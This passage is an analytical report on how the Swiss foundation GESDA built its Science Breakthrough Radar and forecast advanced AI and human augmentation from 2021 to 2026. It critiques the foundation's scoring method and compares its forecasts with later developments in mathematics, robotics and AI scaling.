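# How GESDA has anticipated advanced artificial intelligence, 2021 to 2026

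## What GESDA is and how it makes its Radar

The Geneva Science and Diplomacy Anticipator (GESDA) is a Swiss foundation that asks scientists what their fields may achieve over the next 5, 10 and 25 years and takes the answers to diplomats. It publishes them in the GESDA Science Breakthrough Radar, which first appeared in 2021 and reached its fifth edition in October 2025 (GESDA labels that edition "2026"). The Radar covers some forty fields, from ocean science to quantum computing. It has included advanced artificial intelligence and human augmentation (the use of technology, such as brain-computer interfaces, to extend human abilities) from the start.

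### Founders, money and motto

The Swiss government, acting with the Canton and City of Geneva, approved the foundation on 20 February 2019. The Swiss Federal Council's *Federal Council strengthens Switzerland's position as host state* (2019) describes GESDA as part of a plan to keep Geneva the best place to discuss emerging issues, such as advances in genetics and the effect of AI on work. The foreign ministry contributed CHF 3 million for a three-year pilot, and the canton and the city each approved CHF 300,000, subject to their parliaments' agreement. Work began in September 2019, according to GESDA's *About the Science Breakthrough Radar*.

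The pilot went well enough for the government to extend the mandate to 2032. In *Science diplomacy* (2022), the Swiss Federal Council promised CHF 3 million a year from 2023. It said this would cover just under a third of basic costs, which implies a basic annual budget of a little over CHF 9 million. Private sponsors also contribute. In October 2023, GESDA announced a partnership with Wellcome, the London research foundation, in *Opening of the Geneva Science and Diplomacy Anticipation Summit* (2023).

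Peter Brabeck-Letmathe, a former chairman of Nestlé, has chaired GESDA's board since the beginning. His vice-chairman is Patrick Aebischer, a former president of EPFL, the federal institute of technology in Lausanne. GESDA's *Governance & Team* lists Marilyne Andersen as director general. It also lists Wellcome's chief executive and the editor-in-chief of *Nature* among the board members. Michael Hengartner chairs the Academic Forum, the network of scientists behind the Radar.

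GESDA's motto is "use the future to build the present". It argues that people can still influence which of several possible futures comes about, provided they hear of a breakthrough while it is in the laboratory. GESDA wants to keep societies from deploying a technology before anyone has thought through its effects, and from never deploying a useful one at all. The Radar informs an annual summit in Geneva, which is meant to lead to projects, and so Brabeck-Letmathe described the foundation in a 2020 GESDA press release as "both a think tank and a do tank". The projects that are furthest along concern quantum computing and include the Open Quantum Institute, which GESDA described in 2023 as its first idea ready for a pilot, and a prize competition that GESDA funds jointly with Google.

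*Foresight* means describing a range of possible futures to inform decisions, usually without probabilities. *Forecasting* means predicting specific outcomes by specific dates, so that someone can later score the predictions. GESDA practises foresight, although its dated horizons can easily be mistaken for forecasts. *Science diplomacy* means using science in relations between states, and using diplomacy to govern or support science. GESDA calls its approach "anticipatory" because it tries to bring scientists and diplomats together early. *Anticipatory Science Diplomacy* (Gual Soler, 2025) sets out GESDA's framework for this approach.

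Three more terms come from AI. A *language model* is an AI system that learns from large amounts of text to predict language, which also lets it produce language. ChatGPT runs on one. *Scaling* means improving AI models by training larger ones on more data with more computing power. *Alignment* means making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend.

### From a list of topics to three horizons

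The Radar's topics date from spring 2020, when the Academic Forum identified emerging topics in four broad fields: quantum technology and advanced AI, human augmentation, eco-regeneration and geoengineering, and science and diplomacy. That year 68 experts took part in nine workshops and more than 22 interviews, which produced a long list of candidate topics. GESDA (2022) conceded in the method section of its second edition that a small group had made the selection and that the list leaned towards that group's research interests and worldviews. New topics now often begin as invited essays. If an essay shows promise, GESDA may set up an "Anticipation Committee" of researchers under an academic chair. By the fifth edition there were more than 30 such committees, 13 of them new. GESDA counted advanced AI among the new ones, although the topic had been in the Radar since 2021.

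The forecasts come from workshops, which GESDA describes as online meetings of two to four hours, each divided among four sub-fields of the topic. Participants receive questions beforehand about what breakthroughs lie ahead, what obstacles stand in the way, when those obstacles might be overcome, and what the consequences would be at 5, 10 and 25 years. A lead discussant opens the discussion of each sub-field, and then everyone joins in. GESDA does not ask the group to agree on the most likely future, and it wants the text to include disagreements. It also calls the approach "opportunity-driven rather than narrowly risk-focused", which matters for AI because much of the expert argument in that field concerns risk.

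Science writers then turn the discussion into a brief for readers without a scientific background. The participants review and edit the draft, and the chair approves it. This review checks whether the writers understood the scientists, but it is a weaker check on whether the scientists were right, since the reviewers are the people whose views the brief reports. GESDA publishes the participants' names but doesn't attribute statements to individuals, so readers can't trace a forecast to the person who made it.

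The finished brief sets out expected advances at each horizon. The 2023 edition had 324 advances across 42 topics, or about eight per topic. GESDA revises the briefs each year, sometimes only slightly. *My contributions to the 2024 GESDA Breakthrough Radar* (2024), by one of the writers, describes some of that year's briefs as earlier texts "lightly updated". To check whether a five-year forecast came true on time, a reader therefore has to find the edition in which its wording first appeared.

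Alongside the workshops, GESDA runs a much larger survey to score the topics. In 2022 it wrote to 8,680 researchers, chosen with the publisher Frontiers for their citation records, expertise and, where possible, geography. It received replies from 743 people in 70 countries. GESDA gives the response rate as around 6.3%, but its own figures work out at 8.6%. The respondents were mostly senior and mostly from Europe and North America, and GESDA did not present them as a representative sample.

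The difference between workshops and surveys matters when reading the large contributor totals that GESDA advertises. The total for the first edition's year was 543, but the briefs came out of 25 workshops with 104 scientists, about six for each of the 18 topics.

| Edition | Scientists in that edition | Scientists since 2021 | Topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 543 | 543 | 18 |
| 2022 | 774 | more than 1,000 | 28 |
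| 2023 | 848 | 1,542 | 42 |
| 2024 | no separate figure | 2,100 | 40 |
| Fifth (October 2025) | no separate figure | 2,390 | 42 or 43 |

The yearly figures for 2021 to 2023 add up to 2,165, more than the 1,542 individuals GESDA reported at that point. Many scientists must therefore have contributed more than once. The total for 2024 comes from GESDA, and the total for the fifth edition comes from its launch announcement (GESDA, 2025).

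The number of topics in the Radar varies by source, even for the same edition. Complexity Digest's *GESDA Science Breakthrough Radar* lists 24 areas for the first edition, but a briefing by GESDA (2022) lists 18. The second edition's text mentions 37 topics in one place, while its graphic shows 28. For the fifth edition, GESDA's *2025 Geneva Science and Diplomacy Anticipation Summit Impact Report* (2025) gives 42 topics and its introduction to the Radar gives 43. By autumn 2026, GESDA's *The Anticipation Summit* still listed 42 topics and gave the size of the community as more than 2,400 scientists from over 90 countries, but the graphic in GESDA's *Science Anticipation* showed only about thirty topics, under five renamed themes.

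### Anticipation Potential

The Radar's circular graphic shows each topic as a dot. Topics farther from the centre have a higher Anticipation Potential, which is GESDA's score for how worthwhile it would be to focus and act on a field now. The score doesn't measure risk or likelihood, so a high score doesn't suggest that a breakthrough is coming. GESDA has defined Anticipation Potential in at least three ways.

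The early Radars used four dimensions, and the 2022 edition gives the arithmetic. Respondents estimated when significant advances would arrive (T). They rated the transformational effect (E), which is the average of three things: how far the research converges with other fields, how widely its results would spread, and how much they would disrupt. They also rated awareness among people outside the field (A) and "existential impact" (I). That last phrase has nothing to do with extinction here. It covers changes to what it means to be human, to how people live together and to the sustainability of the planet. GESDA inverted the scores for timing and awareness, so that a nearer date and a lower profile both raised the result, and then combined the four:

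Anticipation Potential = 75% × (T + E + A) / 3 + 25% × I

The weights look lopsided but are not. Three dimensions share the 75%, so each of the four counts for exactly a quarter.

Under this formula, a well-known field can score lower than a less disruptive one. In its commentary on an early Radar, GESDA observed that quantum computing was undeniably disruptive but that companies and governments were already drawing up roadmaps for it. Quantum biology, the study of quantum effects in living things, had attracted little notice, and researchers expected no major breakthrough for two decades. Suppose, with invented scores out of 10, that quantum computing gets 7 for timing, 9 for effect, 2 for awareness (low because it is already well known) and 6 for impact. Its overall score is 6.0. Quantum biology might get 3 for its distant timing, 7 for effect, 9 for awareness and 7 for impact, which makes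 6.5. It scores higher overall because so few people are thinking about it. The actual leader on that Radar was ocean stewardship, partly because few people were aware of the need to harness the oceans' biochemistry.

For the 2024 edition, GESDA (2024) described the score differently, as based on how uncertain a field's breakthroughs are over the next 25 years, how transformative they would be, and how much opportunity countries have to act together now. GESDA repeated this description in the fifth edition. It does not give weights for these factors in either introductory essay.

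In the method that GESDA had online in November 2026, half of the score is the significance of possible advances, split equally between their impact on research and their impact on people, societies and the planet. The other half is the room for action, split equally between the timespan of the expected advances and the openness of the field, meaning how unsettled its directions, theories and instruments still are. The score is a plain average, so each of the four parts again counts for a quarter. Public awareness is no longer included, and a longer wait now raises the score instead of lowering it. GESDA says that the metric tracks "scope for action, not urgency". This is reasonable, since people have more chance to steer something that is still far off, but it means that a field whose experts expect great changes soon will, other things being equal, score below one whose experts expect them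 in 25 years. Quantum biology, which lost a full point to quantum computing in the example above because its advances were expected later, would now gain from that timing.

Scores from different editions are therefore not comparable unless GESDA recalculates the old ones with the new formula. GESDA presents the current metric as comparable from year to year, but it can be so only while its definition stays the same. Within one edition, specialists answer the survey questions about their own topic, so a difference between two topics' scores may partly reflect how enthusiastic each community is about its own work. A score such as 0.6073, in GESDA's 2025 data, is also more precise than the opinions it is based on.

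### What GESDA claims for the result

In its explanatory texts, GESDA is modest about its forecasts. It wrote in the 2023 edition, and again in the fifth, that the trends are "not absolute predictions" and may develop in unforeseen ways. In the 2023 edition it also took no position on whether an advance would be desirable. GESDA has warned that writing about things that have not happened tempts people to treat them as facts.

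GESDA is less careful in its publicity. The press release for the fifth edition called the advances "imminent realities", and *A Letter from the Chairmen* called them "emerging realities". A diplomat who reads only the front matter could become far more confident about them than the workshops justify, since participants didn't have to assign any probabilities.

It is also hard to tell whether the Radar works. The OECD's *The value of anticipation* explains that when anticipation averts a crisis, there is no crisis left to compare with. Some analysts therefore assess the quality of the process instead. GESDA launched a similar assessment at the October 2025 summit, a High-Level Review of the Radar led by Stephen Toope, president of the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research. GESDA (2025) asked the ten-member committee to examine the Radar's scope, the robustness of its method, the format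 of its output and its dealings with researchers.

GESDA calls the committee independent. Its members come from Europe and four other continents, but one of them, the current president of EPFL, has a tie to GESDA through Hengartner. He chairs GESDA's Academic Forum and is president of the board that, according to Swissinfo, oversees Switzerland's two federal technology institutes, including EPFL. The committee held a private workshop at the summit and planned its main meeting for early 2026 (January in one GESDA account, February in another). No findings appear to be public as of early December 2026. Since the fifth edition came out, GESDA has rewritten the formula for Anticipation Potential and renamed the Radar's themes, but it is unclear whether it did so on the committee's advice.

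## Advanced AI and human augmentation in the first four Radars, 2021 to 2024

The first Radar, published on 7 October 2021, put AI and quantum computing in the same theme. GESDA (2021) counted 216 expected breakthroughs across the Radar. This total matches 18 topics with four sub-fields each and one breakthrough per sub-field at each of three horizons (18 × 4 × 3). If the breakthroughs were distributed this way, advanced AI had 12, the same as every other topic.

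GESDA treated AI as one of several new ways to process information. By 2024 the group also included robotics, augmented reality, collective intelligence (how groups of people solve problems together) and "unconventional computing", which might use light or living cells, according to GESDA's *Quantum Revolution & Advanced AI*. This grouping is reasonable for a survey of laboratories, but less helpful to a reader who wants to know how much AI could change other fields, because brain implants and computer-aided diplomacy are in other parts of the Radar.

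At the launch, Aebischer called the Radar a "beta version". He also said that some of the disruptive work in AI was now taking place in big technology companies, which had recruited many of the best people, and that he wanted those companies in the discussion, according to the proceedings (GESDA, 2022).

### What GESDA expected in 2021

GESDA had previewed its AI forecast five months earlier, on 10 May 2021, at an online afternoon event on the future of AI. It ran the event with EPFL researchers as part of Applied Machine Learning Days (AMLD), EPFL's machine-learning conference. The speakers included Michael I. Jordan of Berkeley, Pushmeet Kohli of DeepMind and Eric Horvitz of Microsoft.

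The organisers described progress in waves. The "second wave" was deep learning, in which neural networks (programs loosely inspired by the brain) learn statistical patterns from large amounts of data. The organisers expected this wave to continue for another five years, driven by more data and computing power, and to spread into "more and more specialized application areas". They also said that deep learning transferred poorly from one task to another, was easy to fool and almost impossible to interpret, and cost so much that only a few organisations could pursue the most ambitious projects.

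A "third wave" would follow in 10 to 25 years, with machines that use context and common sense, learn from much smaller datasets and perform "basic forms of reasoning". The fourth wave would be artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can match people across most intellectual tasks. Researchers disagreed about whether it would come within 25 years. The organisers listed by AMLD took probabilities from a survey by the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre at Oxford: a 10% chance of AGI within 9 years and a 50% chance within 45.

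The organisers were right about the cost and right that data and computing power would keep driving progress, but they expected specialised tools. The product that brought the technology to the public 18 months later was a general-purpose chatbot. Reasoning also came earlier than they expected. By the 2024 edition, GESDA was crediting the largest models with "limited reasoning", which had emerged as the models grew, without the new kind of algorithm that the third wave was supposed to bring. Taking the borrowed 10% seriously would have prepared a reader in 2021 better than relying on the waves.

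GESDA's publicity was bolder than its forecast here too. It introduced the topic with a video called "Truly intelligent machines are coming", but the examples beneath the title were chess programs, self-driving cars and virtual assistants. The video title reappears in GESDA's *Artificial Intelligence*, from the fifth edition.

### After the chatbots

ChatGPT came out in November 2022, shortly after the second edition of the Radar. In a 2024 supplement to the Zurich newspaper NZZ, GESDA's leaders recalled that they had conceived the foundation before applications of AI "abruptly entered our lives", and said the acceleration of science had confirmed their basic assumption. That acceleration did support their case that governments need earlier warning, but the Radar was meant to prevent such abrupt arrivals and had already been running for a year when ChatGPT came out.

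GESDA's 2023 overview of advanced AI covers chatbots, image generators and coding assistants. Its central question is whether deep learning needs to be replaced, which the 2021 waves had largely treated as settled. The overview reports two views without choosing between them. Some researchers expected that only better methods would make AI adaptable, efficient and trustworthy. Many others thought that further scaling could fix the remaining faults well enough for many purposes, and that society should prepare for AI that outperforms people at a wide range of tasks.

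The 2024 edition divided the topic into four sub-fields. One of them, "Deeper machine learning", covered large models. Their performance had so far risen reliably with size, but they did much worse at mathematics and logic, which led GESDA to suspect that they might be relying on memorisation. They also invented facts, and they could not learn continuously from their interactions because training fixed their abilities. Researchers disagreed about whether greater scale would fix these problems, and GESDA noted that theory lagged too far behind practice to settle the question.

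GESDA's *Multimodal AI* covers systems that handle several kinds of data, such as text, images and sound. Its five-year entry, headed "The knowledge industry is entirely disrupted", describes AI that automates a wide range of office tasks and makes long videos indistinguishable from human work. It also describes a shortage of data that pushes developers to train models on the output of other models. In the ten-year entry, AI has learned from more kinds of data, grasps physical concepts and social dynamics, and works safely beside people in shops, care and education. The new data might also lead to episodic memory and "in-context learning", which could open a path to AGI.

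In-context learning is the ability to pick up a task from examples in the prompt, without retraining. OpenAI had demonstrated it with GPT-3 in 2020, so GESDA was predicting for ten years ahead something that language models could already do. The scientists may have meant in-context learning with new kinds of data, but the entry is unclear. The 25-year entry is cautious and gives little detail. GESDA predicted that general AI systems would use many data streams to understand the world, but said that what happened by then would depend heavily on the next few years. The chatbots it described on the same page could already analyse complex images.

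"Intelligent devices" run AI themselves instead of sending data to a distant server, which protects privacy and avoids delays that could be dangerous in, say, a self-driving car. GESDA's *Intelligent devices* forecasts that simple models will be ubiquitous in factories, fitness trackers and homes within five years, and that better simulations will make it much cheaper to train robots and vehicles within ten. It expects the most advanced models to remain large and centralised, while the AI most people use each day runs, and increasingly trains, on devices near them. This is one of the more useful forecasts in the set because someone could test it by measuring where the computing takes place. Within 25 years, the built environment is expected to respond to people almost undetectably, and GESDA expects this "ambient intelligence" to raise questions about where human agency ends and machine agency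 begins.

GESDA's pages show the Anticipation Potential of these sub-fields as charts, without figures.

### The forecast that depends on scaling

"Alternative AI" covers methods that might supply what deep learning lacks. Neurosymbolic AI combines statistical learning with structured knowledge, causal AI aims to distinguish causes from correlations, and Bayesian AI uses probability to handle uncertainty. According to GESDA's *Alternative AI*, the prospects of all these methods depend on *scaling laws*, the regular relationships measured between a model's performance and its size, data and computing power.

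The five-year entry is headed "An entirely unpredictable era for AI achievement". If the scaling laws hold, the alternatives to deep learning will probably become "intellectual backwaters". If scaling runs into fundamental barriers, the most advanced systems will probably combine many kinds of algorithm, and the best combinations will make general intelligence possible. At ten years, scaling may "peter out" and revive interest in the alternatives, or larger models may spontaneously develop the missing abilities. The 25-year entry describes only one outcome, in which deep learning "continues to dominate" and draws money away from its rivals, while cognitive science provides more clues about the missing ingredients of general intelligence.

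Someone unsure about the near future can still be confident about the distant one, but they need a reason to expect different paths to end in the same place. GESDA doesn't give one, and its 25-year entry doesn't fit either path very well. If scaling works, larger models should have developed the missing abilities long before then, and there would be no missing ingredients to look for. If scaling fails, hybrid systems should be ahead, and deep learning would not be overshadowing the alternatives.

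The entries make much better sense in reverse order: deep learning dominates for five years, scaling may falter at ten and renew interest in the approaches it had overshadowed, and at 25 nobody can tell what will happen. GESDA's multimodal forecast also places the warning about unpredictability at the 25-year horizon. Most likely, someone swapped the first and last entries. If so, the participants who reviewed the text and the chair who approved it both missed the error, and a diplomat who trusted the page would have read the forecast in the wrong order.

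In either order, it is hard to say what would prove the forecast wrong. GESDA has an entry for scaling whether it holds or not, so news about scaling alone cannot refute the forecast. The link between scaling and the alternatives is easier to test, because it would fail if scaling continued and the alternatives flourished anyway. One of GESDA's examples suggests this could happen. Google DeepMind had recently used a neurosymbolic system to solve geometry problems at the level of human experts, while deep learning was still advancing. To score the forecast properly, GESDA would have to define how much improvement counts as scaling "holding", and how little funding or use makes a method a backwater.

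The claim that deep learning will dominate is easier to disprove, since it fails if the leading systems rely mainly on something else. It can be tested in 2049 as printed, or in 2029 if the entries have been swapped.

The fork is still somewhat useful to policymakers because it identifies scaling as the thing to watch. It would have been more useful if GESDA had asked its scientists which branch they thought more likely. One contributor to the 2024 edition, the neuroscientist Chris Eliasmith, did take a side. *The Dawn of Exogenous Cognition and the Global Governance Imperative* (Heilprin, 2025) reports his argument that language models were a significant step towards human-level "artificial cognition" but would need to be combined with models of the brain.

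### Human augmentation

GESDA has also used several names for human augmentation. The 2021 announcement called the theme "frontiers and limits of human resilience". Later editions called it "Human Augmentation", and since the fifth edition it has been "Augmenting Human Potential", alongside a theme called "Designing Machine Realities". GESDA's *Human Augmentation* lists six topics: cognitive enhancement, human genetic engineering, healthspan extension, the future of consciousness, organoids (simplified organs grown in the laboratory) and future therapeutics. In 2022 the healthspan and consciousness topics had bolder titles, "Radical Health Extension" and "Consciousness Augmentation".

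Much of this is medicine, but GESDA observed that the line between therapy and enhancement is blurred in genetic engineering, so some forms of enhancement may be closer than people expect. The same is true of work on the brain, the area of human augmentation where AI matters most.

A brain-computer interface (BCI) records brain activity and turns it into commands for a machine. Some BCIs also stimulate the brain. An AI model translates the recordings. Researchers train it on recordings paired with what a person was seeing, saying or trying to do, and it then infers the same things from new recordings. In the fifth edition, GESDA's *Cognitive Enhancement* reported that AI systems were reconstructing images and speech directly from brain activity.

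Individual brains differ, which limits what a model can learn from one person. GESDA therefore expects models within five years that pool data from many people and read complex emotional and cognitive states. In its ten-year outlook, the emphasis moves from reading some states, such as depressed mood, to regulating them. A "closed-loop" system would record continuously, use AI to decode the patient's mood, adjust the stimulation or medication, and then record the effect. GESDA expects built-in systems of this kind to transform the treatment of some brain disorders within 25 years. The hardware is a serious obstacle, because implants are mostly rigid and dry while brain tissue is soft and moves.

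"Exogenous cognition" is GESDA's term for handing mental tasks to external systems, and eventually joining those systems to the brain. Here the fifth edition is unusually specific:

| Horizon | Electrodes in an implant | Expected uses |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 10,000 | Treating spinal-cord injuries |
| 10 years | Up to 50,000 | Relieving pain, managing mood, controlling machines in battle |
| 25 years | Millions | Enhancing cognition, treating memory loss and psychosis |

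These forecasts will be much easier to score than those for AI because anyone can count electrodes. However, they seem to conflict with GESDA's own survey, reported on the same page, in which researchers expect no major breakthroughs in exogenous cognition for 12 to 15 years. Either the respondents would not call a 50,000-electrode mood implant a major breakthrough, or they disagree with the workshop participants. The "whole-brain" interfaces, with millions of electrodes, would sample only a small fraction of the brain's roughly 86 billion neurons, and GESDA expects recording every neuron to remain a challenge even in 25 years.

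Exogenous cognition need not involve surgery. In the 2024 edition, according to Heilprin, GESDA thought our eyes and fingers would probably remain the most effective connection to outside systems. GESDA gives implants more space in the fifth edition, but it also expects glasses and earbuds to collect brain data and eventually provide "personal daemons" that offer virtual support. "Monitoring of brain states" also became "Decrypting the brain", and the account of basic cognition shifted from decline in old age to AI models of how the brain produces thought. The topic's Anticipation Potential rose from 0.516 in 2024 to 0.607 in the fifth edition, according to GESDA, but it is hard to know what the rise means because the content was rewritten.

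One of the 25-year expectations from 2024 also depends on solving open problems in AI. *I, Robot. Who's in Charge of Building Our World?* (Heilprin, 2025) describes brain implants coupled to "robust, verifiable AI systems" that augment human abilities. GESDA had called the inner workings of neural networks opaque, which makes them hard to verify.

### Questions about identity

GESDA asks how every topic might change "who we are, as humans". At the 2021 launch, Marie-Laure Salles, director of Geneva's Graduate Institute, connected this question to transhumanism, the use of technology to go beyond human limits. According to the GESDA proceedings, she saw this as a break with technology's older purpose of improving the lives of as many people as possible, and she wanted social scientists involved from the start.

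The fifth edition raises more practical concerns: who may read from or write to a brain, who owns the data, whether only some people will gain new abilities, and whether relying on devices will weaken natural ones. For the period after 2050, GESDA mentions "direct cerebral advertisements, identity hacking and the potential for identity destruction", but does not explain what destroying an identity would involve. The closed-loop mood implant is a better case to consider because privacy rules would not solve the problem it raises. If software detects and corrects a low mood before the patient notices it, it is unclear whether the calm that follows is the patient's own.

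Diplomats have first addressed the data that neurotechnology collects. *Neurotechnology and the Governance of the Mind* (Heilprin, 2026) describes discussions at the UN Human Rights Council about how existing rights to privacy, dignity and freedom of thought apply to neurotechnology. GESDA has warned that consumer devices that collect brain data may fall outside current regulation. At GESDA's 2025 summit, Aebischer said the foundation would take a more formal approach to an ethical framework for BCIs.

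## The AI forecasts of October 2025, set against events and AI-specific forecasting

GESDA divided AI into four new sub-fields for the fifth edition of the Radar, which it launched at the same summit. The 2024 edition's forecast had depended on whether scaling would hold. GESDA's *2026 Executive Summary and Highlights* instead reports a "growing consensus" that AI needs new approaches before its performance can improve significantly. The summary also says that it is "extraordinarily difficult to know what's coming next", but that a smooth continuation of current trajectories is unlikely.

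The sub-field "World-modelling and embodied AI" combines work on world models, the internal representations of its surroundings that let an AI system predict the effects of actions, with work on AI that controls a body, usually a robot. The sub-field "AI foundations" is the search for principles that could repair or replace deep learning, above all a grasp of cause and effect. The horizons in GESDA's AI brief fall in 2030, 2035 and 2050, counting from the launch.

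| Sub-field | 5 years | 10 years | 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generative AI | Current designs keep improving; new ones learn from less data | Models combine more kinds of information; ethical alignment mechanisms reach practical use | "Adaptive creativity" and breakthroughs in science and the arts |
| World-modelling and embodied AI | Rudimentary world models in simulations; early robotic planning | Better planning in open-ended tasks; robots that keep learning | Human-like manipulation and exploration; advanced self-awareness |
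| AI for science | Faster discovery in data-rich fields | Routine use for hypotheses and simulated experiments in some areas | AI autonomously generates and tests theories |
| AI foundations | More robust models that reason about causes | New representations replace models based on correlation | Models aligned with human values and democratic ideals are standard |

### A mature field with a limited score

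Generative AI, the technology behind chatbots and image generators, is the sub-field most diplomats will have used, but its Anticipation Potential is limited. According to GESDA, researchers see it as transformative but already mature, with effects that are widely known and fairly clear. That lowers its score under both the fifth edition's definition, in which uncertainty raises the score, and the later formula, in which long waits and openness do. Researchers thought significant advances in world-modelling and embodied AI were almost ten years away and highly uncertain, which raises that sub-field's score.

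This is consistent, but it relies on the researchers being right that generative AI is mature. People usually expect a mature technology to improve slowly.

GESDA does not appear to have published a sixth edition in 2026. October would have been the natural time, but La Télé's *L'IA et les records de vitesse de la science* (2026), on the opening of that month's summit, mentions no new Radar, although it describes AI as everywhere on the agenda. GESDA now publishes briefs on a rolling basis, and the AI brief is undated, so its wording may have changed without a new edition. The brief appears to have been partly updated. It labels the score with the two dimensions of the later formula, but the commentary underneath still refers to awareness and the need for multilateral cooperation, which that formula leaves out.

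### AI in science

The 25-year entry for AI in science is the boldest of the twelve. GESDA forecasts AI systems that autonomously generate and test theories, simulate virtual organisms, connect abstract reasoning to physical experiments and begin to contribute foundational principles. It also forecasts that AI will be the "curator" of numerous disciplines by then, but doesn't define the term.

Within 13 months of the launch, AI had helped settle three of the best-known open questions in mathematics and computer science. The first was the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and mathematicians did not know whether a smooth flow could develop infinite speeds. On 8 September 2026 OpenAI published a computer-checked proof that it can when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. About 10,000 AI agents found the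 proof in 88 hours, as Live Science reported in *Why would you ruin your career?* (September 2026).

In October, OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, according to The New York Times in *How AI just blew up a key tenet of computer science* (2026). The hypothesis states that the worst-case time needed to solve 3-SAT grows exponentially with the number of variables, *n*. 3-SAT is the problem of finding true-or-false values that satisfy a list of conditions, each involving up to three variables. Refuting the hypothesis required an algorithm that solves 3-SAT in 2^o(n) steps, where the exponent grows more slowly than *n*. Researchers had assumed the hypothesis, or a stronger version of it, to show that many other problems are hard, and those results have now lost that support, as Lance Fortnow explained in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (October 2026). In November, the Riemann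 hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, was also proved with AI.

In mathematics and theoretical computer science, these results achieve much of what GESDA forecast for 2050. AI found answers that specialists had sought for decades, and a computer could test at least the first two. It is less clear how autonomous the work was. Anthropic posted its own refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (October 2026), and reported that an internal Claude model had found the core algorithm with no human input. Credit for Navier–Stokes is disputed. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing of unpublished work he had done with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, but OpenAI denies having seen that work. If Buckmaster is right, people supplied an important idea. Buckmaster and Alpöge later proved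 that the equations can blow up with no outside force. That proof was heavily AI-assisted, according to Terence Tao's *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity...* (November 2026).

The rest of the 25-year entry is a long way off. People had chosen all three questions well before AI could work on them. Nobody needed a laboratory to check the answers, so the results are not evidence about virtual organisms or physical experiments. Three theorems also do not make AI the curator of a discipline. The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis comes closest to a contribution to foundations, but it removed an assumption rather than supplying a new principle.

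GESDA's five-year entry is more revealing because it names the fields where AI would speed up research first. These are data-rich fields such as astronomy and genomics, since GESDA reasoned that the pace and cost of producing data hold discovery back. A science ministry using the Radar to decide which researchers to warn first would probably have started there. The forecast may well come true by 2030, but mathematics has a different advantage. It produces hardly any data in this sense, but a computer can check a formal proof reliably and with little computation, so a company can set thousands of agents to work and discard the failures. Checking also addresses AI's tendency to offer plausible but baseless explanations, which GESDA was right to stress. Mathematics was a new topic in the fifth edition, where GESDA expected AI to "assist mathematicians in their work".

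### Robots

GESDA was more cautious about robots. In its five-year entry, it forecast that researchers would combine vision, sound and language with rudimentary world models in simulated environments, and make early progress in robotic planning. In *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (November 2026), Google DeepMind announced a proof of concept in which a humanoid robot running its models picked and packed car parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines, succeeding 96% of the time. Because the robot worked in a factory rather than a simulation, part of the five-year entry was out of date after 13 months.

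The ten-year entry forecasts much more, including planning in open-ended tasks and robots that keep learning from experience. Picking and packing car parts is a narrower job, and a failure rate of one in 25 is still high for a production line.

In *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (November 2026), the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis instead had general-purpose language models control a simulated humanoid in ten tasks. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 episodes. GESDA had recorded a debate about whether approaches based on language models could generalise to domains such as 3D worlds. Evidently they can to some extent, although the best model's 39 failures fit GESDA's phrase "limited grounding in reality" quite well. Neither test settles whether these systems have good world models, because a robot's success rate doesn't measure how its software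 represents its surroundings.

The humanoid test also shows a weakness in how GESDA divided the topic. GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude, which found the algorithm for 3-SAT, are both generative models, so some of the most striking progress in the sub-fields GESDA treated as open came from the one it treated as mature. A diplomat who used the scores to choose which part of AI to watch would have paid less attention to the technology driving progress in the others.

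### More than brute force

GESDA claims in several parts of the brief that AI must move beyond "brute-force scaling". In the five-year entry for generative AI, it expects significant advances in other ways of learning. It also argues that transformers, the neural-network design behind today's language models, are powerful at predicting text and pixels but inadequate for the continuous signals of the physical world.

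Some of the best evidence on this comes from *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026), in which OpenAI published its record of *pretraining loss*. Pretraining is the stage at which a model learns to predict text, and the loss measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen, here OpenAI's own code. Under the standard scaling laws, each further reduction takes more computing power than the last, so progress should slow down. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, calculated from these data that loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025 (*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, November 2026).

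This counts against the view that pretraining was running out, but gains that outrun the scaling laws also suggest that something besides scale is contributing. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer and the lead author of a well-known 2020 paper on scaling laws, wrote in the company's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that algorithmic progress had dominated the growth in AI capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, and outsiders had typically overestimated the figure. Ho and colleagues, in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025), had estimated that algorithmic efficiency improved about sixfold a year, so developers could match a given result a year later with about a sixth of the computing. Kaplan still called computing power "perhaps the most important resource"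 for AI research.

So GESDA was right that scale alone would not account for progress. But Kaplan's figures do not show that a new paradigm was responsible, because algorithmic progress includes anything that gets more out of the same amount of computing, such as a better training recipe.

*Humanity's First Exam* (November 2026), by Kelly and colleagues at Google, gives better support to GESDA's more specific complaint, about robustness and signals from the physical world. The paper tests models on 544 questions that people find easy, built from questions that some model had already got wrong. The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but averaged 86% when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and close variants of a question. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped far less there than with text.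 This is close to the weakness GESDA had identified, but "inadequate" is a strong word for models that get nearly everything right on the first try. The results also don't show whether fixing the remaining errors requires a new architecture or more of the progress that Kaplan describes.

The executive summary's claim that AI would need new approaches to improve significantly has held up worst, because AI improved significantly within a year. Either the new approaches arrived almost at once, which GESDA gave no reason to expect, or AI could keep improving without them for longer than GESDA's scientists thought.

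### How AI forecasters work

AI researchers have tried to make progress easier to measure. METR's best-known measure is the *time horizon*, which is unrelated to the Radar's horizons. METR records how long skilled people take on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and then gives the same tasks to an AI model. Models tend to succeed at short tasks and fail at long ones, so METR can estimate the task length at which a model succeeds half the time.

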